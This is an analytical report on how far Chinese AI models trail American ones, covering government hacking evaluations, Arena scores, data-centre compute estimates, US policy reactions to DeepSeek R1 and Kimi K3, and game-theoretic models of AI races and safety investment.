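UK AISI compared open models with closed ones, but both open models were Chinese and the closed ones were American, so the result roughly measures the Chinese lag in hacking. It may overstate that lag slightly, because UK AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models. A more serious limitation is that the American models in the comparison all predate April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. Its figures can't be used to predict how soon an open model will repeat those jumps.

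As of July, Kimi K3 trailed the best American models in tests of cyberattack ability. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 reached step 17 of a test attack called *The Last Ones* on average, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two most reliable American models. The testers also asked models to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The best American models ran code of their own choosing on the target in 20 cases on average, and K3 did so in none. Refusals do not explain the difference, because the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards and K3's did not stop it from trying.

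The two institutes did not give the lag in months, and K3's overall hacking score is based only on those 41 flaws. Still, K3 was clearly much further behind in hacking than its reputation as a near-equal of Anthropic's Fable suggests.

### Why Stanford finds almost no gap

Stanford's figures come from public votes on Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena. In March 2026 the leader, Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points and the top Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464, a lead of 39 points, or 2.7%. In February 2025 o1 had led R1 by only 5 points, or 0.4%. China was therefore closer just after R1 than a year later, on the same measure used to claim that the gap has closed.

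The percentages themselves mean little, because Arena's scale has no natural zero. If the site added 1,000 points to every model's score, no vote would change, but the gap would shrink from 2.7% to 1.6%. Only the difference in points matters. Arena's scale resembles the Elo ratings used in chess, for which the usual formula is:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference/400))

With a 39-point gap, voters should prefer the American model about 56% of the time. R1 trailed o1 by 5 points, so voters should prefer o1 about 51% of the time, a difference few users would notice.

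The best American score rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that pace, the 39-point gap equals about five months of progress. Stanford's closed gap and Epoch AI's lag of several months are therefore much the same finding, one in points and the other in months. A rival can be months behind and still produce answers that most people like nearly as much.

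A good Arena ranking may partly reflect practice for Arena itself. Stanford HAI cites an analysis by Singh and colleagues (2025), who argue that companies can privately test several variants of a model there, and that extra data from Arena helps a company rank higher.

Press reports often give the gap as a percentage too. Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, put the Chinese shortfall at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of between 10% and 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3%. The downward trend is consistent with UK AISI's finding that the lag in hacking has shrunk. But each percentage depends on the scale used, so Bloomberg's 6% in June doesn't mean that China was further behind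 than in March, when Stanford found 2.7%.

### Computing capacity

The American lead is much larger in computing capacity than in models. In spring 2025, shortly after R1's release, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers more than 500 systems, put the American share of their total performance at about 75% and the Chinese share at 15%.

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains how China could produce competitive models despite export controls. The controls have less effect on a single training run than on a country's whole AI industry. A determined company can gather enough chips for one good model even when chips are scarce. The shortage still limits how many other models the country can train, how many experiments its researchers can run and how many users its companies can serve, none of which a model's test scores measure.

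Cottier and Bye (2026) made a detailed comparison for Epoch AI in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centres. Huawei does not publish the site's computing capacity, so they used satellite images to identify the cooling equipment on and around the buildings. They estimated how much heat this equipment could remove, and therefore how much power the computers inside could draw. To infer which chips the buildings held, they used Huawei's chip sales and assumed four months between sale and installation.

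The Horinger site has an estimated 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. One 910C has about 76% of the computing power of an Nvidia H100, a common unit of comparison, so the site has the capacity of around 81,000 H100s. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The estimate's 90% interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, and even the top of that range would be only about 12% of Colossus 2's capacity.

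According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data centre in the world had the capacity of about 80,000 H100s in August 2024, and the record has since doubled every seven months. Horinger is therefore about 27 months behind, more than three times the lag that CAISI found for V4. It will probably fall further behind. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that it will grow by about three quarters, to 141,000 H100s, by early 2028, while the record would double twice in that period at its recent pace.

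Horinger alone is an imperfect guide to China's computing power. Cottier and Bye found two other Chinese data centres that may match or slightly exceed it, and Chinese companies also use American chips, some rented abroad. But figures for chip production and spending also suggest that the United States is ahead. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's total computing power. According to Brookings, Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

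Huawei's worst shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip's processor. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese factories increase production. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Together these changes would only about halve Nvidia's lead in total computing power.

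### Unreleased models and adoption

Nobody outside the companies can measure the lead in unreleased models, but OpenAI's o3 offers some evidence. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, a month before DeepSeek released R1, but did not release it until April 2025. So when commentators wrote that DeepSeek had caught up with OpenAI's o1, OpenAI had already shown o1's successor. The measured lag depends on whether it is counted from o3's announcement or its release. DeepSeek-V3.2 still scored below o3 in December 2025, over eleven months after the announcement and over seven months after the release, although OpenAI may have improved o3 between those two dates.

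Chinese companies, like OpenAI, keep models private for a while, so whether the United States lead is larger in private models than in public ones depends on which side waits longer. A company that plans to sell access to its best model may wait to test it or to get enough chips to serve it. Those reasons matter less to a company that gives its model away for others to run.

Adoption is easier to observe. In March 2025, two months after R1, people used DeepSeek's chatbot over 800 million times and ChatGPT 5 billion times, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. About a sixth of ChatGPT's traffic was remarkable for a new app, but far from parity. Better models do not always attract more users. Kimi K2 Thinking outperformed R1 in every subject CAISI tested, but in its first month people downloaded it from Hugging Face only a tenth as often as R1.

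The American lead in computing can help Chinese models spread. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that data centres with American chips also run Chinese open-weight models for their customers. The United States could therefore lose ground in adoption while keeping its lead in chips.

### What a lag in months means for capability

A lag of seven months means more when models improve quickly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of task that a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need for it. For several years this length doubled about every seven months. In November 2026 METR reported that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. If the follower traces the leader's path a fixed number of months later, then:

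leader's task length ÷ follower's task length = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

| Lag | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 7 months | 2.0 | 3.85 |
| 9 months | 2.4 | 5.7 |

If the best American model can handle tasks that take a person 20 hours, and the best Chinese model is seven months behind, the Chinese model would manage 10-hour tasks at the slower pace of progress and about 5-hour tasks at the faster one.

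The calculation assumes that a lag found on other tests also holds for task length, which nobody has established. UK AISI's results give some reason to doubt this, since GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short hacking tasks and nearly seven months behind on the long simulated attack. If Chinese models are generally weaker at long tasks, the true ratios are larger than those in the table.

The lag in months can shrink while the gap in capability grows, if progress speeds up. The midpoint of UK AISI's range for the lag fell from 8 months in 2025 to 5.5 months in 2026. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every seven months, an 8-month lag means the leader's model can complete tasks 2.2 times as long as its rival's can. If it doubles every 3.6 months, a 5.5-month lag means tasks 2.9 times as long. A leading company can use the lag to estimate how long it could pause before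 a rival matched its current model, but the ratio is a better guide to how much more that model can do today.

### How forecasts made after R1 turned out

R1 led some people to predict that Chinese companies would soon catch up, and others to predict that they would fall further behind once progress required many more chips than China could get. Amodei's essay supported the second view, since he expected the most powerful models to need millions of chips by 2026 or 2027. Checking either prediction requires choosing how to measure the lead.

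Neither has come true so far when the lead is measured in months. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average after 2023, and V4 was about eight months behind in spring 2026. After the high point of R1, Chinese companies fell back during 2025, as the scores on Arena and Epoch AI's index both indicate, then closed some of the distance again in mid-2026 with GLM-5.2 and K3. DeepSeek's newest model was still behind o3 at the end of 2025, although extrapolating from R1 would have suggested parity by then.

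The forecast of a widening gap was more accurate for computing. If China had a fifth of America's installed capacity in 2025 and its main chipmaker now produces a twenty-fifth as much as Nvidia, its relative position will worsen unless it can keep buying or renting foreign chips. So far, this disadvantage has not clearly lengthened the United States lead in months. The ratio of American to Chinese capabilities may have grown, but only because progress became faster, which may have had nothing to do with chip limits.

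RAND's argument from May 2025 has held up best, because Chinese companies have kept releasing competitive individual models while China has remained far behind in total capacity. But the argument partly explained what had already happened, so it deserves less credit than a dated prediction would.

Brookings' suggestion that scarcity would make Chinese engineers more efficient is harder to assess. V4 was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of the seven tests for which CAISI compared costs. Across the seven, V4 ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. UK AISI put the cost of one long run of its simulated attack at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 for V4 Pro. These figures are only weak evidence of better engineering because they depend on the prices companies charge, and a company may charge very little to win customers.

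Recent news points towards a longer lag. On 27 November 2026, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Nine months is well inside the range of four to fourteen that Epoch AI has found since 2023, and a single slow release could produce it. Supporters of the controls will probably claim success if the lag reaches nine months, but their claim would be much stronger if several Chinese companies in a row released their best models at least nine months behind American ones.

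## How officials, companies and investors read the releases

Epoch AI and CAISI try to measure the frontier lead in models, but officials and executives act on their beliefs about it, which they often form before anyone has measured it. Competitive pressure depends on those beliefs, and the intensity of the race depends on how they act.

The size of the lead, the pressure people feel and their conduct can each change without the others. DeepSeek-V3 narrowed the lead on 26 December 2024, but hardly anyone in Washington or on Wall Street felt pressure for a month. Alarm then spread over the last weekend of January, although R1 had not improved in those few days. Conduct can also change for unrelated reasons. The White House announced the Stargate plan on 21 January 2025, one day after R1's release, which is far too soon for R1 to have prompted it.

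### The response to R1

After the crash in Nvidia's shares, President Donald Trump called R1 "a wake-up call for our industries", and John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, also spoke of a wake-up call. David Sacks, the White House's "AI and crypto czar", said R1 showed that the AI race would be very competitive. R Street Institute's *Ramifications of China’s DeepSeek Moment, Part 1* reports these remarks and puts the total loss in US stocks at $1 trillion.

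Sacks said that President Biden had "hamstrung American AI companies" with his executive order on AI without asking whether China would do the same, and that R1 made Trump's repeal of the order more important. The Republican platform had promised the repeal in the summer of 2024, and Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office and the day DeepSeek released R1, so R1 did not prompt the repeal.

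The R Street Institute also treats Trump's replacement order, which aims to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", as a sign that officials had come to see how much national power depends on technology. Trump signed it on 23 January, four days before the crash. The order followed from the revocation, so it is weak evidence of how he responded to DeepSeek, though R1 gave officials a new argument for a policy they had already adopted.

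Companies' statements also need careful reading. On 27 January Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised R1 on X and promised to bring some releases forward. OpenAI released o3-mini four days later. But Altman had said on 17 January, before DeepSeek released R1, that o3-mini was about two weeks away. The release date therefore doesn't show that OpenAI sped up, although Altman's promise is good evidence that the company felt competitive pressure.

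Meta announced on 24 January that it would invest $60 billion to $65 billion in 2025, and it kept to that range after the crash. Investors' fear that companies would buy fewer chips did not come true, at least at Meta. It is harder to tell whether R1 led any company to spend more, because the large budgets were already growing.

Some commentators compared R1 to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that alarmed the United States in 1957. Huw Roberts rejected the comparison in *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, a commentary for RUSI, a London defence think tank. He argued that Western companies already knew many of DeepSeek's techniques and, because DeepSeek published its models, could adopt its improvements and apply them with far more computing power. He thought China was unlikely to overtake the United States in the medium term as long as progress kept depending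 on scale.

Roberts also described two developments that would change his mind. Chinese companies might integrate cheap models into the economy so well that a productivity gap opened, which American policymakers would be slow to notice. Or Chinese scientists might succeed with a different kind of AI, such as systems modelled on the brain, while American companies put all their resources into larger models. Neither had happened by January 2025.

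### The release of Kimi K3

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026, the day before Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In an Associated Press report, *A Chinese Pink Floyd fan is giving Claude and Chat their own*, O'Brien (2026) doubts that the timing was a coincidence. With 2.8 trillion parameters, K3 was the largest open-weight model to date, though outsiders could not download it until 27 July, according to Feng (2026) in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans on Chinese open source*.

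K3's first place on Frontend Code Arena attracted the most attention. People there judge models' work on websites and other user interfaces without knowing which model produced it. K3 scored 1,679, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Lawfare reports that K3 ranked lower on broader measures, coming second on the Vals AI index and third on Artificial Analysis's, and that Moonshot itself said the model "still trails the most powerful proprietary models".

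Price was a large part of K3's appeal. It cost half as much to use as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Bank of America analysts cited by O'Brien, although no earlier Chinese model had cost more. Moonshot had so many customers that it paused new subscriptions.

The day after the release, Axios wrote in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) that the "commanding lead" was gone. American officials had taken comfort in estimates that the lead was six to twelve months, but K3 matched models that had been the most advanced a few weeks earlier. Chow (2026) likewise wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the lead seemed to have shrunk from months to weeks.

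An estimated lead of a few weeks makes sense if K3 is compared on front-end coding with Fable 5, which Anthropic had released in June. But the best American models were far ahead of K3 in hacking. A strong result on one leaderboard should have shortened most people's estimates of the lead, but not to a few weeks.

By mid-September K3 had slipped from third to ninth on Artificial Analysis's ranking, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported the drop in an article that ABC News published under a headline about China catching up, *As the world debates the risks of AI, China closes the technology* (2026). The drop is weaker evidence of a growing US lead than it sounds, because six models only slightly better than K3 would have been enough to cause it.

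### What investors made of K3

The Nasdaq Composite index fell 1.4% on Friday 17 July, about half as much as on the day of the DeepSeek crash. Even that fall overstates K3's effect, because prices might have dropped somewhat without it. Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* says K3 "added further fuel" to a selloff in technology stocks.

Shares of Moonshot's Chinese competitors Zhipu and MiniMax also fell sharply that day, which suggests that investors saw K3 as evidence about competition within China, not only about Chinese AI gaining on American AI. According to The Standard's *Moonshots Kimi K3 debut seen as AIs next DeepSeek Moment*, Goldman Sachs attributed the fall to worries about unstable prices and about how long any Chinese company could stay ahead of the others.

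K3 also revived the question of whether American companies needed to spend so much on data centres. Liu (2026) reports in *Another ‘DeepSeek moment’* that analysts still expected demand for computing power to keep rising. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters needs many chips to serve its users, whichever company made it. The expectation of rising demand may explain why investors were calmer than in January 2025.

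The technology analyst Patrick Moorhead called the response an overreaction much like the one to DeepSeek, though he thought K3 did threaten the revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI. A cheap model slightly behind the frontier can take customers from the leading companies without bringing its maker any closer to passing them.

### One release, several culprits

Within a day of the release, Sacks blamed regulation, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy, and the AI researcher Gary Marcus questioned the roughly $1 trillion that American companies were investing (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows "how you lose the AI"*).

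All three could be partly right, but K3's scores do little to help choose between them. Suppose one analyst thinks American regulation is the main obstacle and another thinks it is immigration policy. Both would have expected strong Chinese models about as confidently, so K3 should do little to settle their disagreement. More useful evidence could include a count of American models that regulators had delayed, or of Chinese researchers who had wanted to work in California and could not get visas.

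Xi told the Shanghai conference that AI should be a "symphony of global cooperation" rather than one country's solo performance. The China Daily editorial *Kimi K3 moment should prompt some to rethink AI's future for common* (2026) said that a few companies control access to AI in the American system, and called the Chinese approach more inclusive. It asked the United States to adapt to no longer having a monopoly on the best AI, and warned against a new Cold War.

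### The dispute over banning Chinese models

K3's release started a dispute in Washington over whether Americans should be allowed to use Chinese open-weight models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department had already considered putting Chinese AI companies on its Entity List, which would have cut off American access to them without a licence. Other officials considered a public warning about the models, and an order that would have made American companies liable for security breaches if they hosted the models.

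Officials who worried about stifling innovation stopped all of these plans. Some of them, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, had left by the time K3 appeared, and officials who saw China mainly as a security threat had become more influential. The complaint about distillation was also older than K3. *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models made in* (O'Brien, 2026) describes a White House memo on it from April. K3 gave new momentum to proposals officials had already drafted, but its influence is hard to separate from that of the change in staff.

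The dispute did not split simply between friends and opponents of China. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that K3 was very good and that distillation could not explain away its performance. He also urged the government to create "regulatory risk" around Chinese open-weight models through informal means rather than a ban. Sacks replied that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competitors. *What will the White House do about China’s new open weight AI* (Nusca, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, an under secretary of defence, called Ball a "supreme idiot".

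For a few days, tough measures looked likely. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for companies that stole American technology through distillation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reported that Trump threatened to block access to Chinese models and that Beijing called the threats "technological bullying".

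Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other American companies then signed a letter asking Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Google and OpenAI at first stayed out but added their names over the weekend of 25 July, leaving Anthropic as the most prominent company that had not signed (Quartz, 2026). Days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described the two companies as allies on the issue. K3 had not changed in the meantime, so OpenAI was presumably responding to the politics.

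The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, summarising a New York Times account, reports that Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles had discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models. After the outcry, they set these options aside for the time being and turned to making American models more competitive. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce official, thought the dispute was mostly about money and market power, with security added on.

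In early August the White House settled on a voluntary framework under which companies can submit closed models for government review. It places no restrictions on open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), and the question of Chinese models remained unresolved. K3 had created plenty of competitive pressure in Washington, but by August that pressure had led to little action against Chinese models.

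The Commerce Department issued a rule on advanced chips in November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) explains that data centres now need a licence before using such chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Exporters also need licences to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

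K3 may have contributed to the rule, because the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot of using Nvidia chips in violation of the controls. But the law firm links the rule to worldwide concern about chips being diverted to China and expected pressure from Congress. By then K3 was four months old and several American models had overtaken it.

### A test for one-sided reasoning

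Conservation of expected evidence can help to identify people who would have reached the same conclusion whatever happened. Suppose an adviser is 70% confident that light regulation is the best way to keep the American lead. He moves to 80% after a strong Chinese release, and would have moved to 75% after a weak one. His confidence before the release should equal the average of those two figures, weighted by how likely he thought each outcome was, but no weighted average of 75% and 80% is 70%. Either he should have been more confident before the release, or he is misreading at least one of the two results.

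Applying the test requires comparing what a person concluded from a strong release with what the same person said when the news was disappointing. The test applies to beliefs and not directly to recommendations, because the same policy can be right in both cases. A doctor can sensibly recommend exercise to patients with high or normal blood pressure, but she can't cite both readings as evidence that exercise works.

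**Deregulation.** Sacks commented so often that his views before and after a release are the easiest to compare. On 8 June 2026, before K3, he put the American lead at six to nine months and warned that overregulation could lose it (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). On 17 July, the day after K3's release, he called the model "concerning" and criticised bans on new data centres and proposals for government approval of new models. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) notes that he had recommended the same policy for years.

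On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI published test results showing that Kimi K3 performed poorly at hacking. Sacks wrote that the panic over Kimi had to stop. InternetUA's *Паніка через Kimi має припинитися* (2026) reports that he said American models were still ahead, that unreleased ones made the gap even larger, and that Trump's light approach to regulation was working.

His view of the American lead passes the test, because he became more pessimistic after a strong release and more optimistic after a weak evaluation. His view of regulation fails it, because he treated both events as support for light regulation. If the American lead on 23 July was evidence that light regulation works, K3's apparent success on 17 July was evidence against it, since the United States had the same light regulation on both days.

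Sacks argues that Chinese companies will not follow American rules, so rules that slow American companies give Chinese ones time to catch up. That is a reason to worry about approval requirements, but it would have been equally true if K3 had flopped, so K3 adds nothing to it. How much the argument is worth depends on how long approval would take and how many dangerous models it would stop, and K3's scores don't measure either.

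**Export controls.** In January 2025 Amodei argued that V3 was on trend and that DeepSeek's success made the controls more important. A year later, with Chinese models further behind, he said at Davos that Anthropic had almost never lost a business deal to a Chinese competitor. According to TBPN Digest's *Dario Amodei at Davos* (2026), he credited chip restrictions with helping to preserve a large American technological lead. After K3, he wrote on Anthropic's website that the company did not want a ban on open-weight models and that the government should concentrate on keeping powerful chips out of the wrong hands.

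Amodei supported the controls after two strong releases and during a weak period between them. This is partly defensible, because a release can affect the case for the controls in two opposite ways. A strong Chinese release suggests that the controls have been less effective than their supporters hoped, but it may also make them more urgent, if a small difference in chips could now decide who is ahead. A weak release suggests that the controls are working and that there is less need to tighten them. An even-handed supporter should concede the point that weakens the case each time, and Amodei tended to stress the one that helped it.

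His forecast that the best models would need millions of chips will prove wrong if Chinese companies keep matching American models in 2026 and 2027 with far fewer chips. K3 is some evidence against it, although Moonshot has not revealed which chips it used.

Smuggling makes this harder to judge. If Moonshot trained K3 on banned Nvidia chips, supporters of the controls can reply that they failed only because the government enforced them badly. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, reasoned this way when he welcomed the November rule, saying that China had exploited loopholes for years and that closing them would protect America's lead (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced*, 2026). This reply may well be correct, but supporters can make it after every strong Chinese release. It would be more convincing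 if they said beforehand how much smuggling they expected and how large a lead the improved controls should produce.

Opponents of the controls can make the same mistake in reverse. The technology specialist Alvin Graylin told DW that the restrictions had forced Chinese labs to be "more creative and efficient". If K3 supports that claim, DeepSeek's slower progress in 2025 should have weakened it.

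Advocates of cooperation with China are harder to test, because they said much more about K3's success than about any disappointing release. Chinese officials provide a partial comparison. Xi called for global cooperation when K3 was new and looked like a triumph. In September, with K3 in ninth place, ABC News reported that Chinese leaders wanted a global framework for governing AI, and also wanted China to develop AI faster and more self-reliantly. They evidently favoured cooperation even without a strong model, and did not stop racing when they seemed to have one. The China Daily editorial's claim that K3 should make Americans reconsider is therefore weak, at least as an account of why Beijing favours cooperation.

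Another argument for restraint depends, reasonably, on K3's quality. *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026) argued that a ban would put American researchers at a disadvantage, since everyone else could still use Chinese models. That would matter much less if the models were poor. The commentary also warned that a crackdown would undo progress in talks with Beijing on AI safety. This is a robust reason to avoid a ban regardless of K3's scores, because Beijing would probably resent a ban even if the model were mediocre.

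Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* reached the opposite conclusion to Sacks. It proposed testing all models, American and Chinese, for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control, and allowing only those that passed onto the American market. A more capable model can do more harm, so on this view K3's strength made testing more urgent, though its poor hacking results slightly reduced that urgency. Citing K3's strength while ignoring its hacking results would be as one-sided as Sacks's reasoning.

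Roberts does better than most because he named in advance the events that would show he was wrong. One of his two conditions, a gradual advantage in using AI, has no date or threshold, so he and a critic could argue for years about whether it had been met. K3 met neither condition. It was another large language model that did well through scale, and it challenged his forecast only by coming closer to the frontier than he might have expected. Sceptics who call the response to each new Chinese release an overreaction have named no such conditions, so they could keep saying this until China was ahead.

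The reaction to K3 suggests that pressure can ease after a strong release as well as rise. Within a week of calling the model concerning, Sacks was telling people to calm down, and the government soon shelved its plans for sanctions. But it took a joint evaluation by two governments to reassure Sacks, and a lobbying campaign by some of the world's largest companies to stop the sanctions. K3's slide down the rankings over the following two months drew much less reaction.

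## What models of races say about learning that a rival is close

Most officials and investors who were alarmed by R1 or K3 assumed that a close rival is a reason to hurry. Researchers have used simplified mathematical models of a race to work out when this is true. In some models, discovering that a rival is close makes a disaster much more likely, while in others it changes little or even makes the race safer. The result depends largely on how much luck matters and on whether competitors can respond to what they learn about each other.

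### A race without luck

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, described a model that several later ones extend. Teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which it cannot change, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so:

score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds the AI. It succeeds with probability s, and with probability 1 − s it causes a disaster that ruins everyone. The losers' precautions make no difference, because the losers don't build an AI.

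A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between them. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad for it as a disaster. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ. When µ is large, teams usually differ so much in capability that cutting safety rarely changes who wins.

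Take two teams that know each other's capabilities. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by cutting its own safety below s minus the gap in capability. Overtaking is therefore worth at most s − gap to the follower. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), the leader's chance of success times what that success is worth to a rival. The follower has no preference between the two when:

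s − gap = s(1 − e), which gives s = gap ÷ e

The leader chooses a safety level of gap ÷ e, or full safety if the gap is larger than e. If it took more care than this, the follower would cut its own precautions and overtake, while taking less would add risk without any benefit, since the leader was already going to win.

With an enmity of 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.6 chooses a safety of 0.6 and accepts a 40% risk of disaster. Suppose it then learns that the gap is only 0.3. If it kept its safety at 0.6, the follower could win by dropping its own safety to just under 0.3. The follower would prefer even that roughly 30% chance of success to the leader's victory, which is worth nothing to the follower. The leader therefore cuts its safety to 0.3, and the risk of disaster rises from 40% to 70%. With an enmity of 0.5, the same discovery would raise the risk from zero to 40%.

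The damage is the same if the leader mistakes an on-trend release for a sign that the gap has shrunk. If the gap is still 0.6 but the leader believes it is 0.3, the leader accepts a 70% risk when a 40% risk would have kept it ahead.

### Why knowing less can be safer

For two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a 42% risk of disaster when each team knows both teams' capabilities, 33% when each knows only its own, and zero when neither knows any capabilities.

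Complete ignorance is safe here because neither team gains by cutting corners. If a team at full safety lowers its safety by one percentage point, it gains half a point in its chance of winning, but it also adds a point of risk in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. These effects cancel out. The authors thought in 2013 that real teams knew almost this little about their own capability. AI researchers knew what resources they had, but not how hard the problem was or which approach would solve it.

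In this example, a team that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of half that capability. A strong team can be careful because it expects to win, while a weak one takes more risks. The stronger team always wins, so the danger is high only when both are weak.

When capabilities are public, the risk depends on how close the teams are. In a quarter of cases, the gap is larger than 1 and there is no risk. In the rest, the risk averages 56%. Two strong teams with capabilities of 1.9 and 1.8 would run a 5% risk if each knew only its own capability, and a 90% risk if they knew each other's. With capabilities of 1.2 and 0.1, making capabilities public would cut the risk from 40% to zero.

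Other values of µ and e give different results:

| Capability range µ | Enmity e | Risk with no information | Risk with private information | Risk with public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The authors call public knowledge of capabilities an *information hazard*, which is true information that can do harm. But in the last row, where the rivals are less hostile and differ less in ability, the race is safer when capabilities are public than when they are private.

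Adding competitors usually makes a race more dangerous. A third team raises the public-information risk from 42% to 53% when e = 1 and µ = 2, because the best two teams tend to be closer together. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, the industry puts more of them into speed and less into safety. In a large enough market, firms race even though they expect building the AI to leave them worse off. These results matter here because R1 revealed a serious competitor that many people in Washington had not counted.

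### What luck changes

The highest score always wins in the 2013 model, but real research is less predictable. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, therefore added luck. They call capability minus safety a state's performance, and assume:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × performance lead))

Here exp is the exponential function and m is the *decisiveness* of the race, or how surely a small advantage wins it. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. A state with a performance lead of 0.3 wins 57% of the time at m = 1, 86% at m = 6 and almost always at m = 20. As m grows without limit, luck stops mattering and the model becomes the 2013 model.

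Luck makes cutting corners less tempting, because a small sacrifice of safety no longer guarantees victory. For two states that know each other's capabilities, with e = 1, solving the equations gives these risks of disaster:

| Decisiveness | Gap of 0.6 | Gap of 0.3 | No gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 2 | 8% | 6% | 0% |
| m = 6 | 46% | 61% | 67% |
| No luck | 40% | 70% | 100% |

Learning that the gap is 0.3 instead of 0.6 raises the risk by 30 percentage points when luck plays no part, but by only 15 at m = 6. At m = 2, the same news slightly reduces the risk, because the leader takes full precautions and all the danger comes from the laggard, which takes bigger chances the further behind it is.

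Making capabilities public can therefore lower the risk of a race by revealing a wide gap, or raise it by revealing a narrow one. To see which effect is larger, Emery-Xu and colleagues averaged the risk over all possible gaps and compared it with the risk when capabilities are private. With µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, public information is riskier only when m is above about 6. Below that, private information is riskier, because weak states assume they are behind and cut corners, even when their rival is just as weak.

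The figure of 6 depends on the values of µ and e. At the values used, the formulas without luck happen to give the same danger, about 49%, for public and private information. With a wider range of capabilities, public information would look worse without luck, and the crossover would probably come at a lower m.

In a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that their version fits AI companies better. Leading laboratories published their results and still invested a good deal in safety, which the 2013 model would not predict for close competitors. This gives some support to adding luck, but companies may also invest in safety to protect their reputations or because their staff insist on it. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own.

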